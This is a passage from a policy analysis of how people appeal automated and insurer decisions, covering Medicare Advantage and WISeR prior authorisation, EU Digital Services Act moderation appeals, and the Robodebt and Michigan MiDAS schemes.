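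The plan may also have its own reasons to reverse a denial on appeal. If it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to the independent reviewer, and if that reviewer disagrees, the plan's star rating suffers. Medicare publishes these ratings, which affect how much the plan earns. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer reversing the denial to taking that risk.

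In Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, and in the individual insurance marketplaces, no case goes to an outside reviewer automatically. Large insurers there reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage, where forwarding is automatic. The patients and services also differ, so automatic forwarding may explain only part of the gap. It could improve decisions if physicians review cases more carefully when they know an outsider will check their answer.

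Refusing first and yielding later could also be profitable. Of every 100 skilled nursing denials, appeals reverse 17 and 83 stand. Traditional Medicare pays about $16,000 for an average stay. At that price, the 83 stays would have cost about $1.3 million, although a plan has to pay for whatever care those patients get instead. A plan that gave in on every appeal would keep nearly all of this saving. These figures don't prove that any insurer denies care on purpose, but reversals cost too little to deter an insurer from doing so.

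The expertise of the specialist who hears the appeal probably doesn't explain naviHealth's high reversal rate. By UnitedHealth's account, the physicians who made the first decisions also had weeks of training in exactly this kind of request. If both reviewers have the expertise, something else must explain why the second disagrees with the first 97% of the time, such as new documents, more attention, or the prospect of an outside review.

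AHIP, the insurers' association, responded in June that the reports ignored well-documented variations in the cost and quality of care after hospital stays, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. Such variation is a reason to check requests, but it doesn't explain why the plans reversed 95% of the denials that were challenged.

In 2022 the same Inspector General published a review of a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019. Physicians re-examined the cases and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered all kinds of service and is now old. It suggests that most denials are defensible based on the case file, even though plans reverse most of the denials that patients appeal. Paperwork and differences in which denials patients appeal must therefore explain much of the high reversal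 rate. If the 13% rate still held, however, plans would be wrongly denying more than 500,000 requests a year.

Plans could learn more from appeals by recording why the successful ones succeeded. If the physician approved the widow's third week using documents the plan had from the start, then the first review failed, but if the approval depended on a letter about the stairs, then the form should have asked about them. Insurers don't have to publish these reasons, and the Inspector General has recommended that CMS start by regularly collecting data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor involved.

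### Why patients don't appeal

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, is a survey of people under 65 with private insurance, so it doesn't cover Medicare Advantage. Of the 4,589 adults surveyed, 21% said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. About half of that group had challenged the denial.

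The survey's figure is more than four times the Medicare Advantage appeal rate, but the two measure different things. People are more likely to remember denials they fought, and they may well count phoning the insurer or asking a doctor to resubmit the request as a challenge. One man in the survey's focus groups planned to "appeal" by asking his physical therapist to reword the application.

Many of those who didn't appeal thought it would make no difference. Others doubted they had the right to appeal or didn't know whom to contact. These reasons have little to do with how strong the case is, so they don't produce the sorting that Shavell described. If the widow knew that plans reverse most skilled nursing denials on appeal, she would at least not think an appeal was hopeless.

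Those who challenged a refusal of prior authorisation won less often than Medicare Advantage patients. The insurer approved the recommended care in 30% of cases, approved different care in a quarter, and kept refusing in a third. Nearly 80% of those who got an answer waited at least two weeks for it. Of everyone refused before treatment, 28% said the denial had made a health problem worse.

If a plan refuses to pay after treatment, the unpaid bill also discourages appeals. Some patients in the focus groups said their clinic had threatened to send the debt to a collection agency while the appeal was pending. One man paid for his laboratory tests because he was afraid the debt would hurt his credit record.

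Privately insured patients who lose an internal appeal can ask for an independent review, and the insurer must accept the result. But federal rules limit this review to denials based on medical necessity, which made up only 5% of denials in one study that the Commonwealth Fund cites. If the plan refuses because someone filled in the wrong form, the patient has no right to an outside reviewer, even though checking the form would not require a specialist.

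### AI-supported prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has required prior authorisation for only a short list of services. On 1 January 2026 CMS began testing a longer list in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a model called WISeR. The longer list includes skin substitutes for chronic wounds, some operations for back pain and implants that stimulate nerves. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors could send requests from 5 January for treatment on or after 15 January.

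Technology companies under contract to CMS use AI to review the requests. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that a licensed clinician must sign off on every denial, so software alone can approve a treatment but can't deny one. This resembles the narrower rule suggested earlier for German tax objections.

The clinicians work for companies with a financial stake in the decisions, because CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, inaccurate or late decisions can reduce a company's pay, and poor performance can lead to a corrective plan, withheld payments or removal from the model. How well these penalties work depends on how CMS identifies inaccurate decisions. If it counted only those overturned on appeal, the companies would face little risk of being penalized for inaccuracy.

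A WISeR denial is hard to appeal. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the doctor can appeal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim for it. If a nerve stimulator costs $20,000 (an invented price), the doctor has to pay for it and implant it before she can argue that Medicare should reimburse her. Most doctors would rather give up or resubmit the request with more documents, which they are allowed to do. The patient cannot appeal either until someone has treated her.

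Resubmission seems to account for most reversals. In Texas, the companies' approval rate rose from about 62% on first submission to 84% after review, according to PYMNTS. If both percentages refer to the same requests, more than half of the initial refusals were reversed without a formal appeal. An official count of appeals would miss these reversals and make the first decisions look better than they were.

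The evidence on delay comes mostly from critics. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Sen. Cantwell of Washington, who opposes the model, describes longer waits at 16 hospitals in the state, using data from the hospitals' own association. Official turnaround times of one to three days look much better, but in a June letter to CMS, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) pointed out that this appears to count only the time the company takes to decide, and not the wait until the doctor receives the tracking number she needs to submit her claim. The office asked for average, median and percentile waiting times for each state, which would settle the question.

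DLA Piper warns that appeals could also pile up. Medicare once paid auditors a percentage of the money they recovered by denying claims, and the resulting appeals created a large backlog. Paying a share of the savings could have the same result here.

### Appeals that patients write with AI

Patients have begun to use AI as well. In a November *Time* article, *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, Semuels (2026) recommends it as a way to fight back against insurers that use AI to deny care. There seem to be no published figures yet on how many people do this or how often they win.

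A chatbot could plausibly help with two of the obstacles in the Commonwealth Fund's survey. It can tell the widow that she has a right to appeal and where to send the letter. It can also read the denial, look up Medicare's criteria for skilled nursing care and ask her about the stairs, which she might not have thought to mention. In Shavell's terms, this lowers the cost of appealing, most of all for people without a doctor or relative who has time to help.

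Easier appeals also attract weaker cases. This is less worrying in Medicare Advantage than in a system where most appeals fail, because plans reverse four-fifths of appealed denials and patients leave nearly nine-tenths of denials unchallenged. The reversal rate could fall a long way while the number of corrected decisions rose. If the appeal rate went from 11.5% to 50% and the reversal rate fell to 40%, appeals would reverse 20% of all denials, more than twice the current share.

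The rules require a physician to review these appeals. If each reconsideration takes half an hour and a physician works 1,800 hours a year, the 470,000 appeals of 2024 would have kept about 130 physicians busy. If patients appealed half of all denials, the plans would need about 570. That is a real expense, but it would be spread across Medicare Advantage's 33 million members, and a plan could also reduce appeals by refusing fewer requests. The later stages are a tighter bottleneck, because denials that plans uphold go automatically to the independent reviewer and may end up before a limited number of judges.

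The letters could also get worse. Jeanniot's award shows how easily a legal AI tool can cite authorities that don't exist, and an invented medical study could damage an honest appeal in the same way. The widow is better off with a short letter from her therapist saying that she can't yet climb stairs. Plans may also use software to summarise the letters for their physicians, and a summary that didn't mention she can't climb stairs would repeat the mistake the appeal was meant to correct.

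## Content removals under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, gives people two ways to appeal when a platform removes a post or suspends an account. They can complain to the platform itself, and can also go to an independent body, whose decisions the platform doesn't have to follow. Users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms since the Act began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

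Suppose a woman in Slovakia shares a newspaper photograph of a man giving a Nazi salute, with a caption in Slovak that condemns him. The platform's software detects the salute but not the condemnation, and removes the post for praising a dangerous organisation.

### The statement of reasons and the internal complaint

When a platform removes a user's content, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, disclose any use of automation and explain how the user can challenge the result. *Trading nuance for scale* analyses 439 million of these statements from eight large platforms over four months in 2023 and 2024, which is more than 40 per second.

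In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions rather than the law. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content* reports that TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those automated decisions later proved accurate. If both rates apply to all 112 million removals in the report, TikTok's systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items. The true number could be higher if TikTok counted a removal as accurate whenever nobody appealed it.

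Under Article 20, the woman has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Software may remove her post on its own, but the platform may not use software alone to decide her complaint, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Like the French rule on administrative appeals, Article 20 doesn't specify how much the reviewer must do, so one employee might supervise software that answers thousands of complaints a day.

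Outsiders can't easily tell whether platforms follow this rule. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported 301 posts that its lawyers considered illegal and filed 134 internal complaints. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) found that X answered 88% of its complaints within an hour, and treated the very uniform response times at X and TikTok as a sign of large-scale automation. Fast responses don't prove automation, since a moderator can read a short post in a minute. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question from January, asked the Commission how it enforces the ban.

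The number of complaints justifies automation less than it seems to. Maynard's *DSA appeals* counts 45.3 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025 for which the largest platforms disclosed the outcome. About 840 full-time employees could have read all of them at one minute each. At five minutes each, the work would have required about 4,200 employees, which the largest companies in the world could still afford.

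The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of those complaints. As with German tax objections, this isn't an error rate. Users who want a post removed may also have a much harder time than those who want one restored. HateAid asked platforms to take down other people's posts, and only 7.2% of its complaints succeeded in 2025, down from 24% the year before, though its sample was small and not meant to be representative.

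A complaint is most useful if it tells the reviewer something new. If the Slovak woman can only press a button to request a review, a moderator who doesn't read Slovak will see the same salute and probably uphold the removal. The law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* describes the Commission's preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. One objection in 2025 was that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users explain their appeals or add evidence.

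### The independent bodies

Article 21 lets the woman take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whether or not she has complained to the platform first. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the requirements for certification. A body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and the people who decide cases must earn the same whoever wins. The body also needs expertise in a type of illegal content or in how platforms apply their terms. A national regulator grants the certificate for up to five years. The certificate is valid throughout the EU but may cover only certain subjects or languages.

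The user pays the dispute settlement body nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body a fee that may not exceed the cost of the procedure, and if the user wins, it must also reimburse her reasonable expenses. The post stays down while the body considers the case. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's page *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*.

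Few disputes reach an out-of-court dispute settlement body. On Maynard's figures, platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in six months. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, received about 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Many people don't know such bodies exist. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by ten of the bodies, describes a platform that mentions them only behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU".

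### Default decisions

When Appeals Centre Europe accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour without judging whether the content broke the rules.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 10,285 decisions. It upheld the platform in 1,193 of them, overturned it after reviewing the content in 1,714, and made a default decision in the other 7,378. Users therefore won 88% of the time. But if the default decisions are left out, they won 59%. The gap is widest for suspended accounts:

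| What the user disputes | Default decisions | Platform overturned when Appeals Centre Europe saw the content |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left up a post the user had reported | About a third | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's post | About two-thirds | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | Nearly all | 35% |

Default decisions are least common for posts that are still online, because Appeals Centre Europe can often open the link. Nobody outside the company can look at a suspended account, so users win nearly every dispute about a suspension, even though the platform was right in most of the cases that anyone examined. The 35% figure is not very reliable either, because it comes from fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 cases, and the platforms may have found it easiest to send the content when the violation was clear.

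User Rights, a body certified in Germany, has the same problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, reports that the body found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. The share was 72.1% where it carried out a substantive legal review. Where the platform should have supplied the restricted content, User Rights decided 66% of disputes on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user.

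Platforms give several reasons for withholding content from dispute settlement bodies. Some say they can't find it. YouTube said in 2025 that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, but the two have since agreed on how to share data. In other cases, the platform argues that Article 21 doesn't apply because it punished "behaviour" and not a post. The ODS Network accepts this argument for things like logging in from a blocked device, but rejects it when a platform suspends someone for repeated violations, because each strike came from a particular post.

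An incomplete record could be worse for the Slovak woman than no record, because she wins by default if the platform sends nothing, while a reviewer who sees the photograph without the caption might conclude that she was praising the man. The ODS Network wants platforms to send the post as users saw it, with its caption, and to include the surrounding thread and the original video when the dispute is about a comment.

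Courts also rule against defendants who don't take part, but they can enforce their judgments, so defendants have a strong reason to turn up. A platform that ignores Appeals Centre Europe loses the case but is free to disregard the decision. It may owe the same fee as if it had cooperated, and it avoids having to find the post.

### How often platforms comply

Unlike an arbitration award, a decision by a dispute settlement body such as User Rights does not bind the platform. Article 21 only requires platforms to engage with these bodies in good faith. User Rights measures how often platforms end up treating content as it thinks they should, including cases where it agreed with the platform from the start. In 2025 this rate was 64.9% overall, close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. The rate at which complainants got what they wanted was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and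 below 7% at Meta.

Appeals Centre Europe doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions. Three civil society groups brought it disputes about hateful posts that platforms had left up. It sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these disputes and knows of only a handful that they carried out. It has had more success in some individual cases. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

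Platforms sometimes reverse a decision once a user opens a dispute. At User Rights, the platform did so at an early stage in 35.8% of completed cases, after seeing the user's explanation. The prospect of outside review may affect Medicare Advantage plans in the same way. The ODS Network complains that some platforms restore the account and then refuse to pay the fee, arguing that there is no longer a dispute.

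A platform that complies may still do so too late. The ODS Network describes a post about an election candidate that a platform took down five days before the vote and put back two days after it. The platform later refused to take part in a dispute because the restriction had expired. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, so it couldn't have had the post restored before the election. The centre could still have had any strike removed from the user's account, which matters because strikes can add up to a suspension.

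### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta had already set up a very different kind of review, the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. Its members are about twenty lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians from around the world. The Board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year about Facebook, Instagram and Threads and chooses a few dozen. Meta has committed to carrying out the Board's ruling on the individual post unless that would break the law. The Board also recommends policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject.

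A case from Colombia shows why an appeal body might take only a few cases and study them closely. In 2020 a Facebook user posted a cartoon that altered the crest of the national police to show officers with raised batons. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched an image in a bank of banned images. A human reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, and the software removed every copy it found.

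In its 2022 decision on the cartoon, the Board reported that 215 people had appealed these removals and that 98% of the appeals had succeeded. Each successful appeal restored one copy, but the image stayed in the bank, where it could cause more removals. In effect, the entry banned everyone from posting the cartoon, and Meta deleted it only after the Board had selected one appeal for review.

The Board also recommended that Meta reassess any image in its banks that attracts many appeals and reversals. Meta can get this feedback with little effort because it already has the numbers. A 98% reversal rate for one image is a reliable sign of error, although a reversal rate for a whole system is not.

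Meta funds the Board through a trust, which also gave Appeals Centre Europe a start-up grant, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. It is reasonable to worry about a reviewer that has received money from the company it reviews, but the results here don't suggest favouritism, since Appeals Centre Europe overturned more than half of the Facebook and Instagram decisions where it saw the content. The Board's bigger limitation is that the Slovak woman has almost no chance of getting her case heard there, whereas an Article 21 body has to deal with every dispute within its field.

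### Choice of body, fees and the lack of binding force

Under Article 21, the user chooses the out-of-court dispute settlement body and the platform pays for the case, so a body that wants more work has a reason to side with users. Reviewers' pay cannot depend on the outcome, which protects them individually from this pressure, but the organisation still needs cases to survive. Critics of consumer arbitration have the opposite worry, that arbitrators will favour companies.

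It is unclear from the published figures whether different dispute bodies would reach different decisions on the same post. User Rights rules against platforms more often than Appeals Centre Europe does in the cases each examines, but they handle different disputes and apply different rules. Regulators could find out by giving the same hundred posts to several bodies and comparing their decisions.

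The uneven quality of dispute settlement bodies is easier to establish. *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), by the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the Act requires "necessary" expertise without defining it, so each national regulator sets its own standard. The DSA Observatory's *The Out-of-court Settlement Mechanism under the DSA* says Article 21 lacks the detailed rules on individual decision-makers found in the EU's general directive on dispute resolution. Regulators can partly make up for this. For example, the Irish regulator's *Article 21 Out of Court Dispute Settlement Guidance and Application Form* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2024) has a section on the expertise of both the managers and the people who decide cases. But HateAid, which brought 50 proceedings before four bodies, found that some bodies decided promptly and others didn't respond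 for months.

CCIA also wanted guidance on fees and safeguards against abuse. The ODS Network answers that regulators already check the fees, that disputes so far show no worrying pattern of abuse, and that platforms are best placed to notice if someone has filed the same dispute with two bodies. These answers are fair, though they come from organisations that depend on the fees for income. They are least convincing for default decisions, for which the ODS Network also expects payment. A default decision takes little work, so a body that makes thousands of them could earn a lot from cases that nobody has examined. A much lower fee would remove that incentive, but it would also make it cheaper for platforms to withhold content, which regulators would have to penalise separately.

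The most obvious weakness of these decisions is that they are not binding, but Eder and colleagues argue that they can still be useful. The reasons given in a decision can help a user decide whether to sue, and platforms must publish the share of decisions they carry out. The DSA also lists compliance with these decisions among the ways the largest platforms can reduce the risks they create. The ODS Network wants regulators to confirm that a platform must carry out a well-reasoned decision unless it has a compelling reason, specific to the case, not to.

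Making every decision binding would make the other problems worse. If a careless body now orders a platform to restore a fraudster's account, the platform can refuse. If it had to obey, fraudsters would look for the most careless body in Europe, and the EU would need a second level of appeal to keep the bodies consistent. It would be safer to start by enforcing a duty on platforms to hand over the content and explain each refusal. Platforms could still disagree with a decision, but only on the merits.

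### Expertise in language, local context and law

To judge the Slovak post, a reviewer has to read the caption and know who the man in the photograph is. If he is a local politician and the caption is sarcastic, a good translation may not be enough. Appeals Centre Europe accepts content in most EU languages, but the woman would have to fill in its form in one of seven languages, which don't include Slovak. The Central European Appeals Hub, which a Slovak regulator certified in 2025, works in Slovak, Czech and English. The freedom to choose a body raises a worry about favouritism, but it also lets people find a reviewer who understands them.

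Language also matters when platforms leave posts up. The Slovak group digiQ brought disputes about attacks on Roma, migrants, gay people and religious minorities, mostly in Slovak. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the disputes it could review, compared with 70% for reported hate speech in general. digiQ chose which cases to bring, so the difference may reflect its selection as much as how well platforms moderate posts in Slovak. HateAid found that platforms also often left up posts that used code words or symbols, which people easily understand but automated filters miss.

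The local context needed to understand a post can come from another country. The Belgian group MDI Global disputed posts that stirred up hatred between Balkan communities living in the EU. A moderator in Brussels might know the language of such a post and still miss an allusion to the wars of the 1990s.

Legal expertise matters less often, since platforms mostly enforce their own terms, but some users need it. Appeals Centre Europe checks only whether a decision fits the platform's policies, so HateAid, which wanted rulings on illegal posts, sent it only two cases. User Rights applies European law and fundamental rights as well as the platform's policies. Because platforms change their terms, User Rights needs the version that applied at the time. Open Terms Archive's *User Rights* describes a collection that records the terms of six services twice a day for this purpose.

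Neither body examines the software that removed or missed a post. A reviewer who reads Slovak can restore the woman's photograph, but the software may still remove the next post like it. Groups such as digiQ partly make up for this by filing many similar disputes and collecting the results. In 2026, Appeals Centre Europe gave the Commission examples from these disputes for a report on the risks that large platforms create, so regulators can ask a platform why its systems keep making the same mistake.

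## Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare department used software to demand, without a legal basis, at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. They could all appeal free of charge to an independent tribunal, which rejected the department's method in hundreds of cases, but the department kept using it. Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and most of the accusations were wrong. The accused could also appeal, but many found out about the decision only after the deadline had passed.

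### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians who receive income support while working irregular hours must report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office has only the totals that employers report, often for a whole year. The scheme known as Robodebt divided the employer's total evenly into fortnights and treated the average as the person's real income.

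Suppose a shop assistant earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, and then has no work until the following July. She claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the second half of the year and truthfully reports no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (the figures and the rule are invented). Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year, which the software averages to $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. On that income her benefit would have been $50, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her for $5,850 plus a 10% penalty, a total of $6,435, although she owes nothing.

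The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but officials used to investigate any mismatch before raising a debt. They examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to disprove the department's figure. This account comes from the overview by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

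The shop assistant might have needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months, and some employers had closed. The department deliberately left the compliance section's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. If she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the software used her answer to raise the debt. It also raised the debt if she had moved house and never saw the letter. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact.

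### What became of the appeals

A recipient could first ask for an internal review. Departmental guidance published by Right to Know, a freedom of information website, lets people choose between an explanation from a "Subject Matter Expert" and a formal review by an "Authorised Review Officer". A reviewer who knows the benefit rules well is not much help if they also accept the department's reading of them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a 2017 tribunal ruling that such debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

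The next step was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed cases afresh. First-tier hearings were private, the department didn't attend, and the decisions weren't published. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, asked the department to answer several questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend. It sent a written reply that ignored two of the questions and didn't address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that an average could not prove a debt. He made four more rulings against the scheme that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

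*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, by the tribunal's president, Justice Kyrou (2024), summarises the Royal Commission's findings about these appeals. Between 2016 and 2022 the first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. Some of the 431 must have come after the scheme ended, too late to warn the department. The Commission found that the first tier had not considered the relevant law in the 114, which makes them weaker support for averaging than they look.

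The department's lawyers concluded that Carney had made no legal error and that there were no grounds for appeal. The department corrected the debt in each case it lost and kept using averaging on everyone else, reasoning that not every tribunal member had rejected it. It could have appealed rulings it disagreed with to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions are usually published. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against challenging one ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

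The Commission concluded that the department could carry on in this way because the tribunal's decisions were unpublished and the department didn't mention them to other applicants or to the tribunal in later cases. By law, the head of the department had to give due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody had told the head about these.

Only the courts ended the scheme, and the department almost avoided a ruling there as well. When a recipient, Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. In a second case, *Amato*, it agreed to a settlement in which the court declared that averaged income couldn't establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone.

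### Refunds and compensation

The government had collected about $751 million from 381,000 people by then. It refunded the money and cancelled the unpaid debts. It also settled a class action twice, as Beach (2026) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court's judgment of 23 June 2026. The government paid about $112 million under the first settlement, in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent, and the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is compensation.

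If the shop assistant paid her bill, she can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or try to prove a larger loss. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028. Someone billed in 2016 could therefore wait twelve years for an individually assessed payment.

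People had to register to receive anything from the second settlement, which therefore relied on them to come forward, as the original system had. About 116,000 registered, so most people with unlawful debts will get only their refund and any share of the first settlement, which did not require registration.

### What changed in Australian law

A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Kyrou described five changes intended to prevent another Robodebt:

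- The president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that show up in the tribunal's cases.
- A senior panel can decide cases that raise an issue of wider significance, and other tribunal members must normally consider its decisions in similar cases.
- A revived Administrative Review Council can investigate systemic problems and report on them to Parliament, through the Attorney-General.
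- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- It must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy.

Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. That seems plausible for the first warning, since the rules would have required someone to pass Carney's ruling on to the president. It is less certain that the department would have stopped the scheme. Kyrou acknowledges that the department could have avoided a senior panel ruling by offering the applicant a favourable settlement, although the president could still have alerted ministers and the Council.

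A department may also disagree with a tribunal. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated some debts by apportioning income between periods. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) records that the department announced in October that it would follow its own interpretation of the law. Tribunals are sometimes wrong, but a department that thinks so should ask a court to settle the question.

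Publication has improved, though most cases probably remain unpublished. The new tribunal published 5,146 decisions in roughly its first eleven months (Robbie, 2025, *A-G moves to streamline tribunal processes with new legislation*). Its predecessor finalised 39,577 cases in the eleven months to May 2024. If the new tribunal's workload was similar, it published decisions in about one in eight cases.

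Carney (2026) tests the reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* by imagining a new scheme with all of Robodebt's flaws except its illegality. Carney concludes that individuals once again have adequate ways to get decisions about them corrected, but that the reforms do too little about harm to a whole group. The public might not learn how such a scheme worked, because agencies still don't have to disclose enough about their software.

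Australia still had no general statute on automated government decisions in September 2026. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended that the government consider one, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and business rules that independent experts could examine. The government accepted this at least in principle and held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

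For now, the authority to automate comes from separate Acts. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that permit it, some with safeguards and some without. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials planning new laws that a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision.

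Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September that would require agencies to disclose automation, let people override it in high-risk decisions and offer a fast review. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she says that for most of a year an algorithm set older people's aged care funding and no official could override it. The government is unlikely to support the bill while it works on its own rules, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

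### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, but it sometimes created them by spreading earnings evenly over a period, as Robodebt did. For example, if a warehouse worker earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven, spreading his pay over all 13 weeks gave $500 a week. He therefore seemed to have been working while he claimed benefits.

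The software then sent him a questionnaire that asked whether he had intentionally given false information to get benefits and listed reasons why he might have believed he was entitled to them. He had ten days to reply. If he didn't, MiDAS found that he had committed fraud, and for many claimants no person checked the finding. A discrepancy in the records may show that someone received too much, but fraud also requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent.

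Robodebt added a 10% penalty, whereas Michigan could charge a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. If the warehouse worker had received $300 a week for seven weeks, he could have to repay $2,100 in benefits and pay $8,400 in penalties.

Claimants accused of fraud had 30 days to appeal. But the agency often posted its questionnaires and notices to the online accounts they had used to claim benefits, which they had no reason to check once they had found another job. It also sent letters to old addresses. Many people first learned of the accusation when the agency took part of their wages or tax refund, and by then the finding was final.

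The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its earlier ones. Of the first 22,427 automated findings it reviewed, 93% were wrong. By the end of the review, it had reversed about 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of another 22,589 that had involved an employee. Unlike a reversal rate on appeal, these figures include findings that nobody had appealed. Employees' involvement seems to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed, and an error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud.

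In September 2015 Grant Bauserman sued on behalf of people whose money the agency had taken. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. The agency first argued that the claims were too late because the six-month period for bringing them had begun when it issued its notices. In 2019 the court held that the period began when the agency took the money. Bauserman's claim was therefore on time, but one of the other two named plaintiffs had still waited too long.

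In 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. They could sue even though an appeal procedure existed, which makes sense when the complaint is that people had no fair chance to use it. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### The objection that appeals burden the people harmed

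Both cases support a serious objection to making automated decisions final unless appealed. The people harmed have to find the errors at their own expense, and each successful appeal corrects one decision without changing the rule that produced it.

Contesting the debts would have taken a lot of time even if nobody hired a lawyer. If each of the 433,000 people billed under Robodebt had spent ten hours finding payslips and writing to the department, the total would have been 4.33 million hours, or about a year of full-time work for 2,400 people. The department had found the same mistake with far less effort in 2014, before the scheme began, when government lawyers advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income.

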